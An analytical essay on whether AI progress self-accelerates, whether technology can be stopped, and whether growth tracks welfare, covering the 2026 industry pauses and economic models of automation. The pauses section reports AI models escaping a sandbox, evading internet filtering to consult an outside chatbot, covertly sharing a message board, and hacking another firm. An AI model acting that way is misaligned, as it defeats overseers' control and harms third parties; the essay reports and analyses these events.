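The 9% estimate would already be above the threshold if the tenfold figure were used. That figure is the most recent, from February 2026, and covers every stage of making a model, while the threefold figure covers only the first stage of training. The tenfold figure may also reflect faster growth in research effort, which would raise the threshold again. The finding that AI is not yet accelerating by itself is therefore reasonable, but it could easily change with these assumptions.

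The 9% estimate is also an average over 16 points. If, for example, productivity doubled over the first 11 points and again over the last 5, the latest figure would be about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising. Two of them wrote in a METR note that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Chips, experiments and money

A loop can also start to accelerate and then stall. Suppose training a model requires two steps that each take 50 hours, and AI can speed up only one of them. Even if that step becomes instantaneous, training still takes 50 hours, half the original time. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts. They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, and less with designing new kinds of models.

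Even clever researchers need chips to run experiments. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power for the final training of models, and most of the rest for experiments. An AI that proposes ten times as many experiments may just lengthen the queue for chips. It could also choose better experiments, but nobody has reliable evidence on how far good ideas can replace computing power. Some improved methods work well only on very large models, so they would achieve little without more chips to train those models.

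Anthropic accepts that chip factories, power grids and the supply of electricity could hold AI back, though it thinks a stall is unlikely. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. These limits matter more the faster AI software improves, because software can improve in an afternoon while a new chip factory or power line takes years.

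Much of the recent progress in AI also came from spending more. The computing power used to train leading models has grown 4–5-fold a year since 2010. If methods became three times as efficient each year, extra computing power accounted for more than half of the combined growth. Anthropic points out that the length of tasks AI can complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven months. This is a real acceleration, but AI did not necessarily cause it, because companies were also buying more chips and hiring more people.

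OpenAI's median researcher used almost no paid AI work in February 2026 but about $600 worth a day by late August, according to a chart described by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). At the rate METR assumed for the speedrun, $600 would pay for four hours of human work. The researchers presumably find the tools useful, but the chart measures how much AI they used, not what they discovered.

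An effective accelerationist could object to separating money from progress, because the techno-capital machine is supposed to turn each into the other. Better AI earns more, and the earnings buy chips for the next model. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a larger version of their model, where it can make AI progress accelerate even when the research loop alone is too weak to do so. But this happens only if better AI brings in enough extra revenue. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, but investors still fund most of their spending. Investors can keep funding the loop for some time because they expect future returns, but eventually sales of AI products have to cover the cost of the chips.

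### What would settle it

Better data could resolve much of this. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how much computing power they use to train each model, since outside estimates have been poor since 2024. They also want to know how companies divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and AI systems that do research. With these figures, economists could calculate how much progress came from better methods and how much from extra spending. If methods improved faster while research effort, including the work done by AI, grew no faster than before, the return to research would be rising.

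An experiment could directly test the weakest link in the loop, which is whether better models speed up research. A company could give a new model to randomly chosen research teams, leave the others with the old one, and compare what they discover over several months, not just how much code they write. The teams would need equal access to chips, and judges who did not know which model each team had used could assess the results. To learn whether computing power is the bottleneck, the company could give some teams more researchers, some more chips, and some both. If extra researchers achieved little without extra chips, automating research would not speed it up much.

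Progress in AI might accelerate without much affecting the rest of the economy, especially if AI mainly improves at tasks that are easy to check. To test the techno-capital machine as a whole, economists would have to look for faster productivity growth in ordinary industries, as Nordhaus did. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

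## Whether anyone could stop or redirect it

How fast a process grows doesn't show whether anyone can stop it, since even very fast growth can end when the money runs out. The claim that the techno-capital machine runs on its own momentum therefore needs separate evidence. People defend it with three theses: that technology follows its own logic, that someone is bound to take each step, and that competition makes restraint futile. Writers often conflate these, but one can be true when another is false. For example, several people might be about to invent the same weapon, while their governments could still agree not to build it.

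### Technology with a logic of its own

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave a bleak version of it in *The Technological Society* (1954). He used "technique" to mean every method that people adopt for its efficiency, from assembly lines to advertising. He argued that people stop choosing between methods once they can measure the results. If one operation saves 95 patients in 100 and another saves 80, a surgeon has nothing left to decide. He also argued that each new technique creates problems that call for more techniques, so technique as a whole grows without anyone planning it.

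This works for the surgeon because everyone agrees on what to measure. Two railway routes may differ in cost, speed, noise and the number of homes in the way, and no measurement shows how many minutes of travel a home is worth. Somebody has to decide that, and another council might decide differently.

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the American economist Heilbroner (1967) argued that the technology of production follows a single sequence, in which the steam-mill has to come after the hand-mill and nuclear power after electricity. His evidence was that inventors often make the same discovery at the same time, that technology rarely makes sudden leaps, and that scientists can roughly predict its capabilities 25 or even 50 years ahead. He attributed the sequence to limits on what people know and can make. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, but an engine that did useful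 work needed large, accurate iron cylinders. James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder in the eighteenth century.

Heilbroner's constraints fix the order of inventions, but they do not force anyone to make the next one. Heilbroner accepted much of this. He noted that interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then in England but did not catch on in either country, because they had neither government support nor market demand. They succeeded in America, where the government supported them and labour was expensive. He accepted only a "soft determinism", in which technology strongly influences how people work but does not determine their politics.

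His conclusion is almost the opposite of the e/acc one. He thought technology feels like an outside force mainly in societies that have released it into the market while their means of guiding it are "still rudimentary". He wrote that the problem would last until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967. On this account, the machine's momentum comes partly from a political arrangement that people could change.

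The historian Thomas Hughes thought that how easily people can redirect a technology depends on its age. In his theory of technological momentum, which he restated in the collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994), people can shape a young technology fairly easily, but a large, established one is harder to change because trained staff, factory owners and investors have reasons to keep it going. Hughes's best-known example was the German chemical company BASF, which learned to make ammonia under high pressure before the First World War. After the war it didn't have enough work for its skilled engineers and costly equipment, so it used them to make methanol and then synthetic petrol. The petrol was too expensive to sell on the open market, and in 1933 the company's successor, IG Farben, accepted a guaranteed price from the Nazi government.

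If Hughes was right, AI can still be stopped or redirected, but this becomes harder every year as companies build data centres and sell shares. A government that waits until it is certain of the dangers will then find it harder to act.

The political theorist Langdon Winner took the feeling of lost control seriously in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), but he traced it to human habits. People adjust their aims to suit the tools they already have, which he called reverse adaptation. For example, a town that has moved its shops to the ring road may come to define good transport as free-flowing traffic, and then build more roads. Cars did not force the town to do this, although each decision made the next one look necessary.

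Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker showed in 1984 that different groups wanted different things from the early bicycle. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled model because it was fast and dangerous, while many women and older riders wanted something safer. Air-filled tyres began as a cure for vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at them until riders who used them started winning. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* gives the similar case of the refrigerator, which uses an electric motor instead of burning gas because of the electricity industry's influence over consumers decades ago. Both cases show people redirecting a technology, but they do not show that anyone could have stopped it, since people would still have had bicycles and refrigerators whichever design had won.

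### Steps that someone is bound to take

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for instance, filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. If Bell had given up, the world would still have had the telephone.

Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, extended this reasoning to AI in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). The essay compares humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley" and argues that physical limits and economic incentives have already settled the course of civilization. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *human agency at stake*, identifies two claims in the essay. The first is that people discover rather than create the "tech tree", a video-game term for a chart of which inventions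 unlock others. The second is that people do not control their technological path.

The record of simultaneous invention is weaker evidence than it looks. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared it to 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, one person reaches for each of about 368 apples, two or more people reach for each of another 264, and nobody reaches for the remaining 368. People can therefore make many simultaneous discoveries and still miss many possible ones. Ogburn and Thomas could count only inventions that somebody had made, because nobody can list the ones that no one has made.

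The table shows what a restriction can do, using the same arithmetic. It gives the chances that a single invention is made within ten years if different people's attempts succeed independently.

| Average number of successes in ten years | Nobody succeeds | One success | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 96% |

Suppose that attempts at an invention would produce three successes in ten years on average, and a law deters two-thirds of those attempts. The chance that nobody succeeds within ten years rises from 5% to 37%, and the average wait for the first success rises from about three years to ten. If the law stays in force for 30 years, the chance that nobody succeeds in that time is again 5%. Such restrictions can delay an invention for a long time but are unlikely to prevent it forever, unless they deter almost everyone.

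An invention also does not have to spread. *human agency at stake* mentions the first navigable submarine, which Cornelius Drebbel built in 1620 to little enthusiasm. Navies did not use submarines in combat for almost two centuries. The LessWrong post accepts that automation is inevitable in the long run but argues that people can still decide where, how fast and for whose benefit to use it. The post is right to separate the existence of a technology from its use, but it concedes too much about the long run, because the evidence that automation is inevitable is thin.

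### Four cases of restraint

Even if each step is feasible, everyone might agree not to take it. According to the thesis that competition makes restraint futile, such agreements will fail because whoever holds back loses to whoever does not, as with the two developers who both skip a safety test. How strongly this applies depends on how much a party loses by holding back, how many parties could break the agreement, and how easily the others would notice.

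| Technology | Cost of holding back | Who could break ranks | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Low once substitutes existed | A small number of chemical companies | Easy, from air samples |
| Nuclear power in the United States | Moderate, since coal and gas could replace it | Any large utility | Very easy |
| Supersonic airliners | Low, since they were costly to run | A few countries | Very easy |
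| Heritable gene editing | Low for most parents | Any well-equipped fertility laboratory | Hard |
| The most powerful AI | Very high | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Data centres are easy to see, but not what runs in them |

CFCs are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve the use of CFCs. Later amendments turned this into a complete phase-out, and every country eventually joined. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and a fund paid for poorer countries to convert their factories. Large chemical companies such as DuPont supported a treaty once they expected to sell substitutes, since it would bind their rivals too.

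The treaty redirected research as well as slowing production. Chemists developed replacements, some of which were powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell sharply. The limits have lasted almost 40 years despite some cheating, but companies had to give up only one method of refrigeration.

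American utilities ordered no new reactors for about 30 years after 1978 and cancelled more than 100 earlier orders. France decided in 1974 to build as many as it could, using a design based on an American one. By the 1990s, reactors supplied about three-quarters of its electricity, compared with a fifth in the United States. Both countries had the same science and a strong need for energy, so technology alone cannot explain the difference. The American halt came about without a decision in Washington, as demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates rose, and regulators demanded more after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Andreessen regards the halt as a tragedy, but it is also evidence against the claim that nothing can stop technology. It was not permanent, as two new reactors at an American plant began operating in 2023 and 2024.

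In 1971 Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner, and two years later regulators banned civil aircraft from breaking the sound barrier over land. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, which flew passengers from 1976 to 2003 but never recovered its development costs. Continuing put them at a competitive disadvantage. Aircraft makers turned to larger and cheaper planes, so the change of direction lasted. The overland ban remained in place for more than 50 years, until President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it in 2025.

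Heritable gene editing means changing an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants will inherit. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had done this to twin girls, and a court sent him to prison for three years. Dozens of countries forbid the practice, and no clinic openly offers it. The case shows that one determined person can take a step that almost everyone else rejects, and that years may pass without further progress. It is only weak evidence that people can resist a tempting technology, because few couples have needed editing. Most who want to avoid passing on a disease can have a clinic test their embryos and choose a healthy one.

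A defender of Mechanize could say that in all four cases people gave up something they could replace. This is a fair objection, and it matters for AI because no substitute exists for a machine that can do most kinds of work. But it also narrows the original claim. If restraint succeeds when people lose little by it, the future is not fixed, and a government could try to reduce what they lose or make cheating easier to detect.

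### The AI pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused its own AI training twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused training of its most advanced models in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for testing. It stopped again in September, when an internal model exploited weak internet filtering to consult an outside chatbot. *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (Exame, 2026) reports that monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the run stopped. The pause lasted 11 days. According to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026), the company used the time to have teams of AI agents attack its defences, and fixed the flaws they found. Since July OpenAI has also been reviewing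 its models' past actions, and it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In July, a public letter called for preparations for an industry slowdown. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry had to slow down so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk qualified his support, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but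 that companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

On 30 November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also began a trial of waiting 14 days before using a new leading model to help build better ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build it first. He asked instead for laws that would slow it down. These laws would require risk assessments, outside audits and independent evaluators inside each company, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and authorities could block training that failed safety standards.

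These pauses were short relative to the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimates that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, a complete stop of 11 days would leave models handling tasks about 6% shorter than they otherwise would, and a complete stop of six weeks about 21% shorter. The real effect was probably smaller, because Anthropic continued smaller research projects during its delay.

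Outsiders also have difficulty checking them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It accepts that the delay was probably real, since Anthropic had already mentioned one in the documents for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic still released two new models in November. OpenAI did not always know what its own systems were doing, either, so an inspector would have to find things that the developer has missed. The blogger thezvi recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models shared what amounted to a message board for months during training, and that the company noticed only after they had hacked another firm, Hugging Face.

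The companies' requests for regulation fit the theory that competition traps them. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it wanted common standards so that careful companies would not fall behind. Fudan University's summary of one proposal for a joint pause gives the same reason for including laboratories in several countries and verifying that they have stopped. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, has a different explanation. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes him calling Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford the fixed costs of compliance and small ones cannot. Both explanations could be true, since a rule that frees the companies from the trap may also keep out new competitors.

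Amodei argues that competition can spread caution too. He tells people who accept jobs at Anthropic to let the companies they turned down know which of its safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In a later post, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence makes others race too, although a company can still set an example from second place.

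Governments have done little so far. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed competition, the pursuit of profit and pushback from Trump among the obstacles to a slowdown. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety that no court can enforce. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe it as a set of voluntary commitments. The signatories met on 3 December and agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

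This does not prove that nobody can slow AI, because the American government has authority over most of the companies in question and decided not to use it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues more generally that regulation changes what is profitable, so nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. An effective accelerationist could reply that the decision resulted from competition, since Trump did not want to fall behind China. That may well be right, but then the question is whether the two countries could reach an agreement.

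Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that the United States should pause AI development as soon as possible to show that it is serious, and then negotiate with China. In his view, making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far more than America's lead over China allows. If China were determined to race regardless, his proposal is for the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing. His disagreement with Amodei depends on how long the safety work will take, since one country could wait alone for a few months but not for ten years.

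### Urging on what cannot be stopped

Effective accelerationists wrote in their first manifesto that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". If so, nobody needs to push it. Yet Verdon, writing as Beff, listed helping the acceleration among the movement's goals and complained that too much regulation slows progress. The New Atlantis found members worried that public fear of technology could "extinguish the light of tech itself", which is hard to reconcile with the manifesto's claim. A writer in CounterPunch sees the same contradiction in Land's admirers, who say that nothing human will survive the coming change but want to speed it up anyway.

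The natural reply is that people can change how fast the process moves but not where it ends. Marx, who faced a similar problem, wrote in the preface to *Capital* that a society cannot skip the stages of its development but can shorten the birth-pangs. Someone can consistently believe that an outcome is certain and still want it to come sooner.

But control over speed brings some control over direction, because people can change the speed of one technology and not another. Suppose AI that can break into power grids is five years away, and AI that can repair the weaknesses is eight years away, so attackers will have the advantage for three years. If a rule doubles the time needed to develop the first, the second will arrive two years before it. Both technologies still arrive, but the weaknesses can be repaired before AI can exploit them. Anyone who accepts that regulation can slow technology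 down therefore accepts that people can control its speed and, to some extent, its direction.

The reply also means little unless the destination is specific. Verdon and bayeslord's "asymptotic limit" is compatible with human flourishing, human extinction and a world of conscious machines, so it hardly specifies an outcome. They also warned that trying to keep civilization as it is would lead to "catastrophic failure", and a society that failed in that way might never reach that limit.

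"Cannot be stopped" may simply mean that no single person can stop it, which is true. One engineer who resigns will not delay AI by a day. But the machine consists of what engineers, investors, customers and officials do, and it would slow down if enough of them did something else. On this reading, it makes sense to urge people either to keep going or to stop, because the momentum depends partly on what people are persuaded to do.

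### Evidence that could decide the matter

Nobody can test the claim that technology will eventually overcome any attempt to stop it, because the claim has no deadline. If a ban lasts for 50 years, a determinist can still say that it will end later, as the ban on supersonic flight did. Similarly, no number of broken agreements would prove that all future ones will fail. To make their positions testable, both sides would have to say what they expect to happen, by what date, and what people would have to give up for it.

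Historians could test whether technology follows its own logic by comparing societies with the same scientific knowledge but different institutions, as with nuclear power in France and the United States. If such societies usually ended up with the same technologies within about 20 years, determinism would look much stronger. Historians could also test the thesis that someone is bound to take each step by looking for inventions that many people could make and profit from but that nobody has made for a long time. Finding many of these would count against the thesis, but they are hard to find because inventors seldom announce what they have decided not to build.

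The thesis about competition is the easiest to test on AI. It would be much weaker if the United States and China agreed to limit the training of their most powerful models for two years, and inspectors confirmed that both complied even though either could have gained by cheating. It would be stronger if they signed such an agreement and one of them secretly trained a larger model within months. A domestic law would be a smaller test. If Congress imposed the 90-day wait, researchers could see whether American companies obeyed it and whether Chinese companies caught up.

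Anthropic's delay is an earlier and weaker test. The company has said it will postpone training again if its security and alignment work is not good enough in January. A second delay would be more convincing than the first, especially if a rival released a better model in the meantime and independent evaluators confirmed that training had not begun.

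## Whether the machine's growth tracks human welfare

The case for slowing or redirecting the machine depends largely on whether its growth makes people better off. Andreessen made the most detailed argument that it does in his manifesto. He measured abundance by falling prices and hoped technology would make all physical goods as cheap as pencils. He also argued that technology raises wages, because employers pay workers according to their marginal productivity, the amount one more worker adds to output. Better tools, like the carpenter's power saw, make each worker worth more to an employer. He thought 300 years of history had proved this.

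The record since 1800 mostly supports his view, because an hour's wage in an industrial country now buys many times what it did then. But wages have sometimes lagged far behind output. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages caught up later in the century, but too late to benefit most people who had started work in a cotton mill in 1790.

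The theory also allows for exceptions, because average productivity can rise while marginal productivity falls. Suppose 100 people in a warehouse ship 10,000 parcels a day. The owner installs robots, and ten people now ship 20,000. Output per person has risen from 100 parcels to 2,000. But if an eleventh worker would add only 50, the owner will pay that worker no more than shipping 50 parcels is worth. Cheaper goods don't help much in that case either, because halving every price doubles buying power only for people who still earn the same wage.

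### What Nordhaus measured

Andreessen's third argument is that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. The figure comes from Nordhaus's work on Schumpeterian profits, the extra profits a firm earns by innovating. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) estimated these profits for American business outside farming and for major industries, and concluded that they are a tiny fraction of what society gains from new technology. In an earlier version, covering 1948 to 2001, he put the fraction at 2.2%. He estimated that innovators capture about 7% of the gains at first, and that their extra profit then shrinks by about 20% a year as rivals catch up.

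If the gains to society last for ever, a simple formula roughly reproduces his result:

share kept = a × r ÷ (r + d)

Here a is the share that innovators capture at first, d is the yearly rate at which their extra profit shrinks, and r is the rate at which people discount future gains. With a at 7%, d at 20% and r at 10%, innovators keep 2.3%.

The low figure therefore depends on competitors being able to copy innovations. If a company captured 30% of the gains at first and lost only 2% of its extra profit each year, it would keep 25% of the gains overall. Nordhaus measured an average for the second half of the twentieth century, and the share could be much higher for an AI company whose rivals cannot afford enough chips to catch up.

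The 2% also leaves out the ordinary return on capital. Someone who rents out a warehouse full of robots may earn a lot without innovating, so owners of capital as a group can receive far more than 2%. The estimate doesn't subtract the losses of people whose skills became worthless or the harm to third parties, either. It is good evidence that inventors have not kept most of the gains from invention, but it is not good evidence that everybody has shared in them.

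### Energy as a measure of progress

The astronomer Carl Sagan turned the Kardashev scale, Verdon's measure of progress, into a formula:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) ÷ 10

P is the power a civilization uses, in watts. People now use about 20 trillion watts, which gives a K of 0.73. A thousandfold increase would raise K to 1.03, roughly the level of a civilization that uses the energy of a whole planet.

Andreessen also wants a thousandfold increase in energy use, but he wants it because he thinks more energy supports more people and improves their lives. On Verdon's scale, a watt counts the same whether it heats a school or runs a calculation whose result nobody will read. The scale also doesn't count gains in efficiency. An LED lamp provides as much light as an old bulb with about an eighth of the electricity. This saves the user money, but K falls unless someone uses the saved electricity for something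 else.

Energy use rose with human welfare in the past because people used the energy. Verdon could reply that civilizations that waste energy lose out to those that use it well, but "well" here means in whatever way helps a civilization grow, so the reply does not connect his measure to human welfare.

### How well output tracks wellbeing

Economists usually measure growth by gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything an economy produces. In *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, the economist Noah Smith defends GDP as a measure of human choice because it adds up what people choose to pay for. He admits that it leaves out leisure and inequality, among other things.

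In *Beyond GDP?* (2010, revised 2015), Jones and Klenow built a measure that includes some of what GDP omits. They imagined someone who will live in a given country (France is their main example) without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, hard-working or idle, or how long they will live. They asked what fraction of American consumption would make that person just as willing to live in the United States as in the other country.

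| | France | United States |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person, 2005 | 67 | 100 |
| Consumption per person | 60 | 100 |
| Life expectancy | about 80 years | 77 years |
| Hours worked per person each year | 535 | 877 |
| Welfare by their measure | 92 | 100 |

Longer lives, more leisure and less inequality each add roughly 10 points to the French figure. Inequality matters because Jones and Klenow assume that each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing. If half of a country's people consume 50 and the other half 150, the average is 100, but someone who does not know which half they will be in should value living there only as much as living in a country where everyone consumes 87.

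Across countries, GDP and this measure have a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match, yet in a sample of 13 countries they typically differed by about 35%. The correlation can be high despite these differences because the richest countries are dozens of times richer than the poorest, so an error of a third hardly changes the order. GDP is therefore a reliable guide to whether life is better in France than in Malawi, but a poor one for comparing France with the United States.

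The results over time favour Andreessen. Between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, welfare grew by an average of 3.1% a year and income by 2.1%, and the difference came mostly from people living longer. Sub-Saharan Africa was an exception. But Jones and Klenow did not measure illness, the natural environment, public safety or political freedom, so a country could become richer and less free without scoring lower on their measure.

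Another approach is to ask people how satisfied they are. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin found that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had not become happier since the 1940s, even though the country had grown richer. One explanation is that people compare themselves with their neighbours, so a raise that everyone gets makes nobody feel better off. In 2008 Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers used much more data and found that people in richer countries are clearly more satisfied. They found no income above which the effect stops. They also found that satisfaction had generally risen with growth, although the United States remained an exception. Easterlin replied that the link between growth and satisfaction disappears over periods of ten years or more.

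The dispute has lasted partly because the expected effect is small. By Stevenson and Wolfers's estimates, doubling everyone's income would raise average satisfaction by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Doubling takes 35 years at 2% growth, and a change in survey wording can easily hide the effect. The comparison between countries is strong evidence that escaping poverty makes people more satisfied, but the evidence that further growth does so in an already rich country is weaker.

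Output can also rise while people use up what they will need later. Smith imagines a small group who live on fruit and then learn to cook the seeds. They eat better and their output rises, until the old trees die and none replace them. His remedy is another invention, a way of growing trees from fewer seeds, but that works only if someone notices the problem in time.

### Goodhart's law

Even a close match between output and welfare might not last. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. British officials had tried to restrain inflation by limiting the growth of bank deposits, and banks responded by arranging loans in forms the official figures did not count. The general form of Goodhart's law is that a measure can stop tracking a goal once people try hard to improve the measure.

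A simple model shows why. Suppose a company can choose among thousands of projects. Part of each project's output benefits people and part benefits nobody, and the two parts vary independently along bell curves. If the company picks the project with the highest output, the fraction of that project's lead over the average that benefits people will typically be

B² ÷ (B² + W²)

where B is the spread of the beneficial part and W is the spread of the wasteful part. If W is a fifth of B, output and benefit have a correlation of 0.98, the same as in Jones and Klenow's data, and 96% of the lead benefits people. If a new technology then creates so many ways of producing useless output that W becomes three times B, only 10% of the lead does. The old correlation gives no warning of this, because it comes from a time when the useless projects did not exist.

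Companies try to earn revenue, not to maximize GDP, and revenue has to come from a buyer. As long as most buyers are people spending money on themselves and their families, companies have to offer what people will choose. This protects human welfare imperfectly, as gambling apps show, but it is much better than no protection. The protection would weaken if machines and companies buying from each other made up a large part of the economy. People might then have little money to spend because nobody needed their work.

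### What an hour of work is worth

Suppose a machine can do an hour of a person's work for $0.50, and an employer cannot tell the results apart. An employer that paid a person more than $0.50 for that work would have higher costs than its competitors. The person is as skilled and her work is as useful as before, but $0.50 is now the most that anyone will pay for it.

Andreessen claimed that comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". The principle is sound, but it does not guarantee a living wage. Suppose that in one hour a machine can write 10 reports or design 20 gardens, while a person can write 1 report or design 4 gardens. The machine gives up two garden designs for each report it writes, and the person gives up four, so she should design gardens and leave the reports to the machine. If an hour of machine time costs $0.50, the machine can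 design a garden for 2.5 cents. An hour of her work, in which she designs four gardens, is therefore worth 10 cents, or $200 for a year of full-time work.

Her wage would be higher if machine time were scarce. If other customers bid its price up to $50 an hour, she would earn $10. Her income would also go further if the price of everything she bought had fallen by the same proportion as her wage. But food and housing take land and energy, which machine owners also want, so the prices of food and housing may fall much less than the price of a garden design.

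In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Restrepo (2025) assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Supplying energy is probably bottleneck work, and performing live music is probably supplementary. He finds that machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people.

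Restrepo argues that machines will do some of every kind of bottleneck work, although comparative advantage might suggest that people and machines should each specialize. If only people did a certain kind, its supply would stay fixed while everything else grew, and it would limit the economy's growth. Once machines do some of the work, their cost determines what it is worth. People can keep working beside them, but each person's wage settles at the value of the computing power needed to replace her. Supplementary work that only people do pays less than this, because otherwise someone would automate it.

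The table illustrates this with invented numbers for an economy where machines can already do all work. Replacing everyone would take 100 units of computing power, and each unit produces 1 unit of output.

| Computing power | Total output | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Workers in the table do not get poorer, but they receive none of the growth. But if AI also does scientific research, Restrepo's equations imply that wages rise as technology improves, although labour's share still falls towards zero.

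Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. If they did not, some of them could set up a zone without AI, work as they used to, and earn their old wages. He acknowledges that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with machines for land or minerals, but he expects AI to increase the supply of such things. In their reply, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that he compares full automation with no automation, whereas workers today live with partial automation and may benefit from it. They add that wages have fallen in the past when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. Total wages can also rise while many people earn less. In Restrepo's model, people with a skill that machines still lack can earn a high premium, but it disappears at once if a new program suddenly becomes able to do the last of their tasks.

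None of this will necessarily happen soon. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do. It found that employing people would remain cheaper in many cases for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Growth in computing power may also slow as chip components approach the size of atoms.

### The economy's need for people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from wages to the whole of society. They think economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and because these systems cannot function without people's work and cooperation. A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she has money to spend because someone needs her work. Kulveit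 and colleagues think the need for people matters more than deliberate influence but is easier to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

In their account, competition could remove that need without an AI rebellion or a sudden leap in ability. A company that requires human approval for every decision may lose to one that lets AI decide in seconds. Investors prefer a business that can copy its workers for the price of more chips. Young people may stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which gives companies even more reason to buy machines.

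Governments would change too. The historian Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive to their people because they needed taxes, soldiers and workers. A state that gets most of its money from taxes on AI companies, and can police its streets with machines, has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Those companies could also spend profits on changing laws and public opinion, making it harder for voters to defend their position. Because economic changes can weaken voters' influence in these ways, Kulveit and colleagues do not expect politics simply to correct what goes wrong in the economy.

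They describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In relative disempowerment, people are comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and materials, and some people cannot afford what they need to live. GDP could grow rapidly in both cases, and Verdon's measure would rise.

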